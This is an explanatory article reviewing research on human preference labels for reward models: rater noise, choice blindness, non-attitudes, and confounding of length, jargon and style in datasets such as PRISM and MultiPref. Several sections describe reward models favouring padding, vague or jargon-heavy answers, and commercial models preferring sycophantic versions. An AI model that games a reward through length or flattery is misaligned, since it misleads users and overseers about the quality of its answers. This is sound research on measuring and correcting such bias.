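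Recording errors matter for training because they shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose 95% of choices would favour an accurate response over one with an error, and 75% a well-laid-out response over a messy one. The true score gaps, in log-odds, are 2.94 for accuracy and 1.10 for layout. If other style improvements are each worth as much as layout and the gaps add up, a response with an error needs three style improvements to beat a plain but accurate one. If 20% of choices are recorded the wrong way round, the shares fall to 77% and 65% and the gaps to 1.21 and 0.62, so two style improvements are enough. A reward model trained on these records would favour some attractive but inaccurate responses that people would reject if their choices were recorded correctly.

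Correcting for errors that never happened is also harmful. If people's preferences really vary and the true shares are 77% and 65%, the correction would make accuracy seem far more decisive than it is. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured this harm in simulations. With no reversed labels, a benchmark fit to the correct labels had a relative error of 0.162, while a method that assumed some reversals had an error of 0.311. A method that gave less weight to unreliable-looking labels had an error of 0.178, only slightly above the benchmark's.

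Many recorded choices can go against the higher-scoring response without anyone making a mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 choices using the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them favoured the lower-scoring response. The scaling trend found with noise-free labels still held, though the fit was slightly looser. Deleting all such choices as errors would remove the evidence of how close the pairs were.

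### Are close pairs less reliable?

Comparing error rates on easy and close pairs is one way to distinguish misclicks from varying preferences. Misclicks should be about equally common on both. If preferences vary as in the Bradley–Terry model, people should almost never choose the worse response in an easy pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites psychological research and uses the second explanation in its simulations, where errors are more likely when two responses have similar scores.

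The memory study suggests the same thing, since people were less consistent about slight preferences than about strong ones. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its agreement rates correspond to score gaps of 0.88 for "slightly better" and 1.70 for "much better", but the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

Clayton and colleagues expected people to be less consistent when two profiles were similar, but saw no such pattern in realistic experiments. This is some evidence for a constant error rate, but it is not conclusive, because choosing between similar profiles can be easy for someone who cares strongly about the one difference between them. An average over respondents may hide how close the choice was for each person.

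Repeat agreement would also be 68% if people had a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and tossed a coin in the other 64%. The source of the disagreement matters because it limits how accurately any reward model can predict choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of "much better" choices and describes this as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement on such pairs. If the disagreement came entirely from coin tosses on some pairs, no model could predict more than about 74% of the choices. If every pair were equally uncertain, a perfect model could reach 85%. The reward model may therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percentage points below the best possible accuracy.

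### Explaining a choice they didn't make

People can also give reasons for a choice without noticing that it isn't the one they made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and the researchers secretly switched the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 raters and pairs of AI responses from a widely used preference dataset released by Anthropic.

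Each rater chose one response from each of 20 pairs. After four of these choices, the next page labeled the rejected response as the one they had selected, and they had to justify choosing it. Raters did not report the switch in 91% of 200 cases. One rater had chosen an explanation linking Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

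This is good evidence that raters' explanations don't reliably show why they chose a response, but weaker evidence that the choices themselves were arbitrary. Raters no longer saw the two responses side by side, and they may have trusted what the page showed more than their memory or been reluctant to complain. Some of the justifications matched the response the rater had originally chosen. Wu didn't repeat the comparisons, so the experiment can't show how often raters would repeat their choices.

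Wu also trained reward models on the same dataset after randomly reversing some of the recorded choices. Reversing 16% of the choices halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses for a small model, while a larger model needed 33% reversed for the same effect. Reversing 10% lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice.

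A reward model should be less certain when its data are less reliable, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily a fault. It is more worrying that the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original data to 0.29 when Wu reversed 30% of the choices. As the evidence about other qualities became weaker, the model relied more on length.

The effect of errors also depended on which pairs they affected. Reversing the choices in the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed the reward model's ability to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. This is an extreme test, because real raters wouldn't get every close pair wrong. But if they make most of their errors on close pairs, tests that reverse choices at random will underestimate the damage.

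### When there may be no preference to record

Swapping error assumes that there is a preference to get wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that developers should question that assumption before deciding how to combine raters' answers. They sort answers into four types:

- **Non-attitudes** are answers from people who have no opinion but respond anyway. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random over time.
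- **Constructed preferences** are judgements that people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. They contain some information about what people value, but a different wording or context could produce a different answer.
- **Measurement artefacts** come from problems with the task, such as a confusing scale or a rater who didn't read the response.
- **Genuine preferences** are attitudes that people really hold, though some are firmer than others.

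Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct preferences while answering, and fixing the task where it produces artefacts. If people's genuine preferences conflict, a developer should represent the disagreement.

Asking raters to repeat a comparison doesn't show whether they interpret the question the same way. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could still make the same choices both times.

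#### The same response, rated twice

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their argument on two existing datasets. One is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a model, then started conversations on topics of their choice, including controversial ones. Up to four models responded to each opening message, and participants rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. They then continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two of its responses at each later turn.

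Kirk and colleagues used sliders instead of forced choices so that people could show how strongly they felt, but acknowledged that the harder task would add noise. Researchers can convert the ratings into pairwise choices afterwards, but not the reverse.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which a participant had rated the same response from the same model to the same message more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and classified them by reading the content and the scores:

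| Type | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A standard reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | A response that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

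The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers had already selected for being inconsistent, so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all PRISM ratings.

The classification also depends on what the researchers thought people could plausibly care about. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But participants saw several responses at once and may have rated each one against the others, so the same greeting might get a higher rating next to a broken response than next to a warmer one.

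Inconsistent ratings don't necessarily mean inconsistent choices. Someone in a bad mood might rate every response 30 points lower than they did the day before but keep the same order, so a forced choice would come out the same on both days. Similarly, adding a constant to every score makes no difference in the Bradley–Terry model. But when someone likes two responses equally, a shift of one or two points in one of the ratings could reverse the choice.

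The estimated rate of inconsistency also depends on which ratings the researchers compare. In their main analysis, 19.9% of 683 pairs of ratings for very similar content differed by at least 15 points. In a check on a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% did.

#### The same request in different words

For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in the dataset that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

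A difference that large is hard to justify if the two prompts are equivalent, but a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. People on average rated one version of the reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the other, and some may have seen a real difference in what the two prompts asked for. In four other pairs, the researcher judged one prompt clearly more harmful, and people rated the other prompt more harmful by over 15 points in only 7.9% of comparisons.

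#### Do the 18.6% of flipped verdicts show noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. If these results are right, inconsistency makes the overall verdict more permissive rather than averaging out like random noise.

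However, the researchers measured inconsistency in an unusual way, as how much each person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to how much that person's ratings varied overall. They didn't ask anyone to rate a prompt twice. A rater who gives every prompt about weapons a 90 can therefore look more consistent than one who gives a question about a museum's sword collection a 5 and a request for bomb-making instructions a 95, even though the second rater is paying more attention to each prompt's content. Li and colleagues built the dataset by writing milder and more harmful versions of similar requests, so careful raters should often give different scores within a theme.

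The headline figure is also uncertain. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent raters took part, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent raters did. The headline figure may combine the two, which total 28 prompts (18.7%). If so, removing inconsistent raters alone would flip about one verdict in nine. These flips show that the choice of raters affects the verdict, especially for borderline prompts, but not that the excluded raters had no real preferences.

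### Can better statistics or more raters fix this?

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that a more elaborate statistical model could absorb the inconsistency, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each rater. They reply that an answer with no information about values needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that a single noise term can't distinguish the two. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning, much as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But they worry that the same 75% could come from people who have no preference and are reacting to presentation.

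Others say that current methods work well enough because errors average out over many judgements, but Ghafouri and colleagues answer that systematic errors don't. The conjoint replications partly support both sides, since average effects were stable even though individuals' choices were not. But a stable average can still reflect a shared bias. For example, if people without a preference all choose the longer response, adding raters makes the wrong answer look more certain.

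Removing careless raters probably won't be enough to make recorded choices consistent, even though inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistency than missing or constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it depends on the content and wording of prompts. They also found that age, education, politics and other personal characteristics predicted very little of it. Clayton and colleagues did find differences between groups, but they measured agreement on repeated questions, which is closer to what a developer would want to know. They also found little evidence that inattention explained the low agreement.

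Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that checking for all this would cost too much. They say developers don't have to retest everything, because even a small set of repeated comparisons would be informative. They answer the suggestion that human feedback will matter less as other training methods improve by saying that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They concede that nobody yet knows how common non-attitudes are in the preference data developers use, or whether filtering them out would produce a better reward model.

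## Can the effect of one attribute of a response be isolated?

Even if raters always chose consistently, a developer would still have to guess which qualities of the winning response they had preferred. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured how often long responses won in MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. They dropped ties and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Long responses won 73% of the judgements.

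Raters can choose longer responses more often without preferring length itself. Suppose long responses are correct 80% of the time and short ones 40%, and raters care only about correctness. Only the long response is correct in 48% of pairs (0.8 × 0.6), and only the short one is correct in 8% (0.2 × 0.4). In the other 44%, both are right or both are wrong, so raters choose at random. The long response then wins 70% of the time. If raters could call those 44% ties, and the researchers dropped them as Ferrara and colleagues did, the long response would win 86% of the remaining pairs.

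Statisticians call this confounding, where an attribute seems to matter because it occurs together with another one that does. Confounding can also hide a preference. If the same raters chose the shorter response whenever they didn't choose based on correctness, the longer response would still win 48% of the time, and the raters would seem not to care about length.

### Regression on measured features

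The cheapest remedy uses data that developers already have. They measure features of each response, such as its length and its number of headings, and add the differences between the two responses to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes:

log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

Some public leaderboards, which rank models by visitors' votes, use this method and call it style control. In their version, s is a score for each model rather than each response. The length term accounts for the wins associated with length, and the leaderboard ranks the models by what remains. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence from crowdsourced votes that controlling for length substantially changes the models' ranking.

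The method assumes that, once the formula accounts for each model's overall quality, length isn't correlated with anything else people care about. If a model writes more about subjects it knows well, its longer responses are also more accurate, and style control removes some of the credit it earned for accuracy. In the invented example, a researcher who measured only length would estimate its effect at 0.85 log-odds. Also recording which responses were correct would bring that estimate to zero, but checking facts takes far more work than counting words.

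Even with a perfect regression, we can't tell whether a preference for length is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues model each rater as adding a personal bonus to the reward of long responses, and prove that the votes don't determine the average bonus. If we add 0.5 to the reward of every long response and subtract 0.5 from every rater's bonus, the predicted choices stay the same. We can tell from the votes that one rater favours length more than another, but the developer has to decide how much of their shared preference counts as quality.

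Ferrara and colleagues added these bonuses to direct preference optimisation so that bias could account for some wins. Ordinary training on MultiPref lengthened a small model's average response from 289 to 385 tokens (pieces of words), and their method removed about half of the increase. An earlier length penalty by Park and colleagues, used at its published strength, cut the average to 138 tokens. But 70% of those responses used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, compared with 62% after ordinary training. Markdown was about as strongly associated with winning as length was, so a model that could no longer gain from length could still gain from formatting.

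### Rewriting a response

A researcher can also have a language model rewrite a response to change a single attribute, but the rewrite may change others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only a text's sentiment, and it nearly always corrected typos as well. A reward model that penalizes typos would then give the rewrite a higher score for a reason unrelated to sentiment.

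Their solution is to rewrite twice. For length, it works like this:

1. Take a short response.
2. Have a language model make it longer.
3. Have the language model make the longer version short again.
4. Compare the two rewritten versions and ignore the original.

Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.5 for typos and adds 0.2 for length. A short response with typos scores 1.0. Rewriting it to be longer also removes the typos, so the longer version scores 1.7. Shortening that version again, without bringing back the typos, lowers the score to 1.5. The effect of length is the 0.2 difference between the two rewrites, since the 0.7 difference between the original and the longer version also includes the effect of removing the typos.

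Reber and colleagues prove that this method works on average under two assumptions. First, side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for typos but less so for length, because lengthening may add filler while shortening may remove a useful example. Second, side effects must change the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the attribute, so a typo must lower the score as much in a long response as in a short one. They don't claim that real rewrites always meet these conditions.

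The method can also estimate the effect of length separately for responses that start out long and those that start out short. Cutting a long response may help a lot even if lengthening a short one does little harm, and an average would hide this difference.

### Do people and reward models like the same rewrites?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare people with reward models on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

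They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language technology. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to have less.

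Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided. They could call a tie, so the choice was not strictly forced. Online workers in the United States and Britain judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expertise, but they knew what the study was testing. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three commercial language models judged them.

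Bharadwaj and colleagues measure skew, which is how often the version with more of the feature wins, and miscalibration, which is how often a model's choice differs from the human majority's. The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4%.

People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. The reward models also chose vague answers more often than people did. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, the reward models slightly less often, and the commercial models roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

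In MultiPref, long responses won 73% of the time, but here they won only about a third. The most likely reason is that a naturally longer response often contains more information, whereas GPT-4o had to lengthen these answers without changing anything else, which mostly adds padding. Jargon shows a similar contrast. In a sample of the reward models' training data, responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it, perhaps because experts use more jargon.

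Raters disliked padding on average, but they did not agree on which padded answers were worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds. Agreement on length was 71.9%, below the 75% expected from three people tossing coins, who would be unanimous a quarter of the time. Even a reward model that matched the raters' average preference exactly would therefore often disagree with the majority on a particular pair. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, at 85.7%.

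The structure results may also be unreliable, because the appendix repeats the instruction for removing flattery where it should give the one for removing structure. If this is more than a misprint, the structure pairs didn't isolate structure.

#### Can more training data repair the reward models?

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. Most or all of these examples were the new pairs, with the original chosen response still labeled as better than the altered rejected one. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

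| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

After the repair, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The reward models chose longer answers less often, but didn't clearly agree more with people about which longer answers to choose. Before the repair, they hadn't favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so the repair overcorrected.

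The new pairs always put the added feature in the losing response, so they couldn't teach a reward model when the feature is useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar problem in work by Bu and colleagues. Balancing response lengths in the training data more than doubled the error rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer response.

### Some datasets show little length effect

Preferred responses aren't always much longer. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed the Anthropic dataset that Wu used and found that chosen responses were only 2.87 words longer on average. Adding length as an input to a reward model that otherwise used only the text raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%.

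This is consistent with the MultiPref result. Most pairs in the Anthropic dataset were close in length, while the 73% covers only pairs with a large length difference. In some of the Anthropic comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and in others the less harmful one. They may have preferred long explanations in the first case and short refusals in the second, so that the two preferences largely cancelled out.

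*PIKA* (2025) also reports a mild preference for longer responses, though a reward model made the choices. The model picked the longest of five candidate responses for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In medicine, by contrast, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred responses were systematically longer but no better on the qualities that matter for safety. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people who asked for shorter responses gave length less weight than others did.

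### Randomising correctness and length together

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should control the relevant factors when they collect preference data, instead of relying on whatever users and models happen to write. The most thorough way to do this is a full factorial design, which includes every combination of the attributes. For correctness and length, it could go like this:

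1. Write four responses to each question: correct and long, correct and short, incorrect and long, incorrect and short. Make the incorrect versions by changing one fact.
2. For each comparison, draw both responses at random from the four and place them in random order.
3. Count how often each version wins, with half a win each when the two are identical.

Suppose the results are:

| | Long | Short |
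|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72% | 70% |
| Incorrect | 38% | 20% |

The attribute effect is 42 points for correctness and 10 points for length. But length adds 18 points to an incorrect response and only 2 to a correct one. In direct comparisons, the long version might beat the short one 54% of the time when both are correct and 80% when both are wrong. This would suggest that extra text mainly makes errors harder to notice.

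The same raters would behave very differently on natural pairs. Suppose they also choose a correct response over a long incorrect one 89% of the time and over a short incorrect one 95% of the time, which fits the table. If long responses are correct 80% of the time and short ones 40%, the long response wins 73% of the time, as in MultiPref. If correctness is random, it wins 60% of the time. So correctness would account for more than half of the long response's lead over an even split.

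Small effects take many more comparisons to detect than large ones. Researchers would need about 20 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that raters choose the longer of two wrong answers 80% of the time, but about 1,200 to detect that they choose the longer of two correct answers 54% of the time. The number of versions of each response also doubles with every two-level attribute added, so five attributes give 32 versions. Raters don't have to see every pair, because an attribute's effect is averaged over the other attributes, but someone has to check that each version has the intended attributes.

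*One Bias After Another* (2026) comes close to this design. For each school mathematics question, it uses a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect answer about as long as the short one. Reward models rather than people score the answers. The paper doesn't include a long incorrect answer, so it can't show whether length makes errors more acceptable.

### What raters infer from length

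Randomising removes the link between length and correctness within the experiment, but raters still associate the two. Someone who can't check a medical answer may assume that a longer one is better researched. This is a sensible guess if long answers outside the experiment are correct twice as often as short ones. But a reward model trained on that person's choices learns to reward length itself. Once the language model in training starts padding its wrong answers, length is no longer a sign of correctness.

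*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgement errors, where an AI judge misjudges quality because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, from judgement biases, where something irrelevant, such as length, systematically changes its verdict. The same distinction is useful for human raters. If raters chose a long answer containing a false claim over a short answer 80% of the time, a researcher could point out the false claim to half of them. If the long answer's win rate in that half fell to about 54%, raters had probably been missing the false claim. If it stayed at 80%, they would seem to prefer a longer answer even when they know it is wrong.

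Zhou and colleagues built their own test by adding irrelevant attributes to responses from Wang and colleagues' dataset. They then used a strong language model to remove pairs in which the addition had accidentally reversed which response was better. But if length biases this model's judgments, it may also remove the pairs that would have revealed a length bias.

Some combinations of attributes are also unrealistic. Nobody can write a thorough employment contract in 40 words, and a 900-word answer to a yes-or-no question will look strange. If a researcher includes such responses, raters may react to the strangeness. If the researcher leaves them out, long responses will be thorough more often than short ones, so length and thoroughness will be confounded again. The researcher then has to compare lengths only where both lengths are plausible.

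### Attention and salience

Even a perfectly isolated effect may not hold outside the experiment. In the model of Fu and Li, people judge an option by a weighted sum of how much they like each of its attributes, with weights that add up to one. An experiment can change those weights by limiting what people think about or by making one attribute stand out.

Suppose that in daily life accuracy has a weight of 0.4, length 0.1, and everything else, such as whether the advice suits the user's situation, 0.5. In an experiment on accuracy and length alone, people ignore everything else. If the ratio between the two weights stays the same, they become 0.8 and 0.2. In general, the experiment multiplies each effect by:

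1 / (total everyday weight of the attributes in the experiment)

Here both effects double. A reward model trained on these choices would still make the right trade-off between accuracy and length. But doubling the scores has the same effect on training as halving β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training would push the language model harder towards both. Training would also neglect everything the experiment left out.

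Salience can change the trade-off between attributes. Fu and Li measure how much an attribute stands out in an option by the distance between its value there and its average across the two options, divided by that average. They then reduce the weights of the less salient attributes and rescale all the weights so they still add up to one.

Suppose response A has nine correct facts and 300 words, and response B has five correct facts and 200 words. Accuracy has a salience of 2/7, or 0.29, and length has a salience of 50/250, or 0.20, so accuracy stands out more. If A had 600 words, the salience of length would rise to 200/400, or 0.50, and length would stand out more.

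Now suppose a reader values each correct fact at 1 point and likes longer responses, valuing 200, 300 and 600 words at 3, 4 and 5 points. Accuracy and length normally have equal weights, but salience halves the weight of whichever stands out less. After rescaling, the weights are two-thirds and one-third. A's lead over B is then:

| | A has 300 words | A has 600 words | Effect of the extra words |
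|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.50 | 3.00 | +0.50 |
| Weights depend on salience | 3.00 | 2.67 | −0.33 |
| Weights depend on salience, both have nine correct facts | 0.67 | 1.33 | +0.67 |

Only length differs in the last row, as in an isolated test. The extra words seem to help even more than they would with equal weights. But when A is also more accurate than B, the same words reduce A's lead by drawing attention away from its accuracy. Salience can also change which attribute matters most. If accuracy normally has a weight of 0.6 and length 0.4, halving accuracy's weight and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 raises length's weight to 0.57.

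Fu and Li tested the model on choices between political candidates and between hotel rooms. Across 67 earlier experiments on candidates, the effect of gender was smaller when the experiment included more attributes, as the attention part of the model predicts. They then varied the number of attributes in their own survey of 1,200 Americans. The estimated gender effect was 0.15 with two attributes, 0.03 with six and −0.08 with eight.

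A second survey of the same size paired candidates who were similar on several attributes, to reduce salience. The gender effect never changed sign, which fits the model. But it didn't shrink steadily, going from 0.45 with two attributes to 0.10 with eight and 0.27 with ten.

The hotel data came from an experiment in which Bansak and colleagues showed people between 4 and 22 attributes. The effects of the view, towels and internet access were fairly stable, but those of minor attributes such as the pillows changed sign. Few of these estimates were statistically significant, so many of the reversals could be noise. The model also predicts only that an effect may reverse or disappear, which makes it hard to refute. The evidence is therefore stronger for inflated effects than for reversed ones.

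Fu and Li recommend using realistic combinations of the attributes that matter most to people. For AI responses, this favours a factorial design in which the two responses can differ in several ways, by amounts that occur in real responses. Pairs that differ only in length are better for testing whether raters react to length at all, but they may exaggerate how much it matters. Bharadwaj and colleagues saw a possible sign of this with structure, which was more strongly associated with people's choices in their rewritten pairs than in the training data. They suggest that raters notice a feature more when nothing else differs.

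## Do people reward in responses what they say they value?

An experiment can show that a response won because it was longer, but not whether the people who chose it would say they want long responses. Researchers can find out by asking people what they value and comparing their stated values with the responses they choose.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu examine this question in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using the PRISM data. Before talking to any model, PRISM participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how important seven attributes were to them. Helpfulness and factuality averaged about 90, fluency 87, safety 81, a range of viewpoints 76, creativity 70, and reflecting the participant's own values 54. Because many people rated several attributes near the top, Chen and colleagues mainly used relative priorities, meaning how far each attribute's rating was above or below that person's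 average.

They then looked at how 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to the same message instead of making forced pairwise choices, so the results apply to forced choices only if people would pick the response they rate higher. The researchers compared each person's ratings of responses to the same message, which removes the effect of some people rating more generously than others. They also adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen.

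The table lists some of the measured features and the change in rating, in points out of 100, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

| Feature of the response | Related survey question | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the user's message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
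| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, although the survey never mentioned it. This is more surprising because Kirk and colleagues had told the models to write no more than 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. The weights are associations in naturally written responses, so some of length's weight may come from the information that longer responses contain.

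### Three ways to measure an attribute

If people reward what they say they value, someone who puts factuality first should give it more weight than someone who puts creativity first. To test this, Chen and colleagues had to measure how factual each response was, and the result depended on the measure they used.

The planned test used text proxies, which are features a computer can count, such as numbers and capitalised words for factuality and phrases like "be careful" for safety. When someone ranked an attribute one standard deviation higher among their priorities, one standard deviation more of its proxy was associated with only 0.09 extra rating points on average. The uncertainty interval runs from −0.08 to 0.25, so the true figure could be zero.

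They also tried a weighted combination of all 12 measured text features, with weights chosen to predict how participants perceived each attribute. Finally, they used other participants' judgements. After each conversation, participants had judged how well their preferred response did on each attribute. The researchers averaged these judgements for each model across half of the participants, then tested whether the other half's priorities matched their ratings of that model's responses.

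| Measure of the attribute | Average effect of stated priorities | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Combination of text features | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Other people's view of the model | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The 0.08 comes from repeating the test alongside the other measures. People who cared more about factuality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found factual. The average effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with other people's view of a different attribute, so it wasn't only because some models were better at everything.

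This evidence is limited, though, because it covers only 21 models. Models that did well on one attribute usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92, so the result depends on fairly small differences between models. Averaging many people's opinions also removes noise that remains when measuring a single response, which could explain part of the gap between 0.08 and 0.93.

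### Judging a quality by its signs

The lens model, developed by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, helps explain these results. As *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* describes it, people judge many things they can't observe directly by combining several uncertain signs, or cues. A listener, for example, judges a speaker's emotion from features of the voice that the emotion affects. The cues fan out from the thing being judged and come together in the judgement, like light passing through a lens.

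*Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies the model to nurses judging a patient's risk. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the patient's actual risk, and its cue utilisation is its correlation with the nurse's judgement. A nurse who cares only about risk can still judge it badly by relying on the wrong cues.

A rater who can't check a response's claims may go by its length, its tone or whether it names a source. In PRISM, participants tended to perceive longer responses as more factual, while the proxy for factuality had almost no relationship with how factual participants found them. Two people who both put factuality first may also judge it by different cues, in which case no single text feature would show that their ratings follow the same priority.

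Poor proxies alone could produce the weak result. Suppose stated priorities have an effect of 0.93 on how much people reward the attribute they perceive, and a text proxy correlates at 0.1 with that perception. The effect measured with the proxy would then be about 0.09. Chen and colleagues found standardised associations with perception between −0.01 and 0.09 for the seven proxies. These aren't exactly the correlations the calculation needs, but they are low enough that the 0.09 in the planned test is weak evidence on whether people follow their priorities.

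### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM participants also wrote comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests about length, and found that 7% of participants asked for shorter responses at least once and 24% asked for longer ones at least once. Both figures are probably too low, because an independent coder's check suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests.

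Participants who asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. The pattern remained when only requests from earlier conversations were counted, so people weren't just explaining ratings they had already given. By contrast, participants' relative priorities on the seven attributes had no detectable relationship with the weight they gave length.

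However, people who asked for shorter responses didn't usually prefer them. By the study's estimates, someone who asked for shorter responses in a quarter of their other conversations, and never for longer ones, would give length a weight of roughly 4 points instead of 5.6, so they would still tend to rate the longer response higher. These people may have wanted less padding, or asked for brevity only when a response was unusually long.

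### Does knowing the person help predict the choice?

A model given no information about individual participants correctly predicted which of two PRISM responses would get the higher rating 65.8% of the time. Adding personal information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points. Participants' written requests and their past ratings of particular models each produced this gain, though the gain from past ratings could be due to chance. The importance sliders didn't detectably help. Using a better algorithm without personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 percentage points.

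People differ in how much they reward length. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, on a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants consistently prefer shorter responses. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to tell who those people are. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated.

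*Drift* (2025) also tried to predict PRISM choices, giving GPT-4-turbo participants' self-descriptions and stated preferences. The model predicted about 57% of the choices correctly. The researchers suggest that people may be unable to put all their preferences into words, but the model may also have made poor use of this information.

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that readers' choices are much more informative than what they say they like. The study asked 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then had each person choose between two passages of about 150 words, 100 times. Readers could answer "unsure", so this wasn't strictly a forced choice. A model trained on a reader's own choices correctly predicted 75.8% of that reader's other choices. Methods that used survey answers, sometimes together with choices, were right about 50%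 to 63% of the time.

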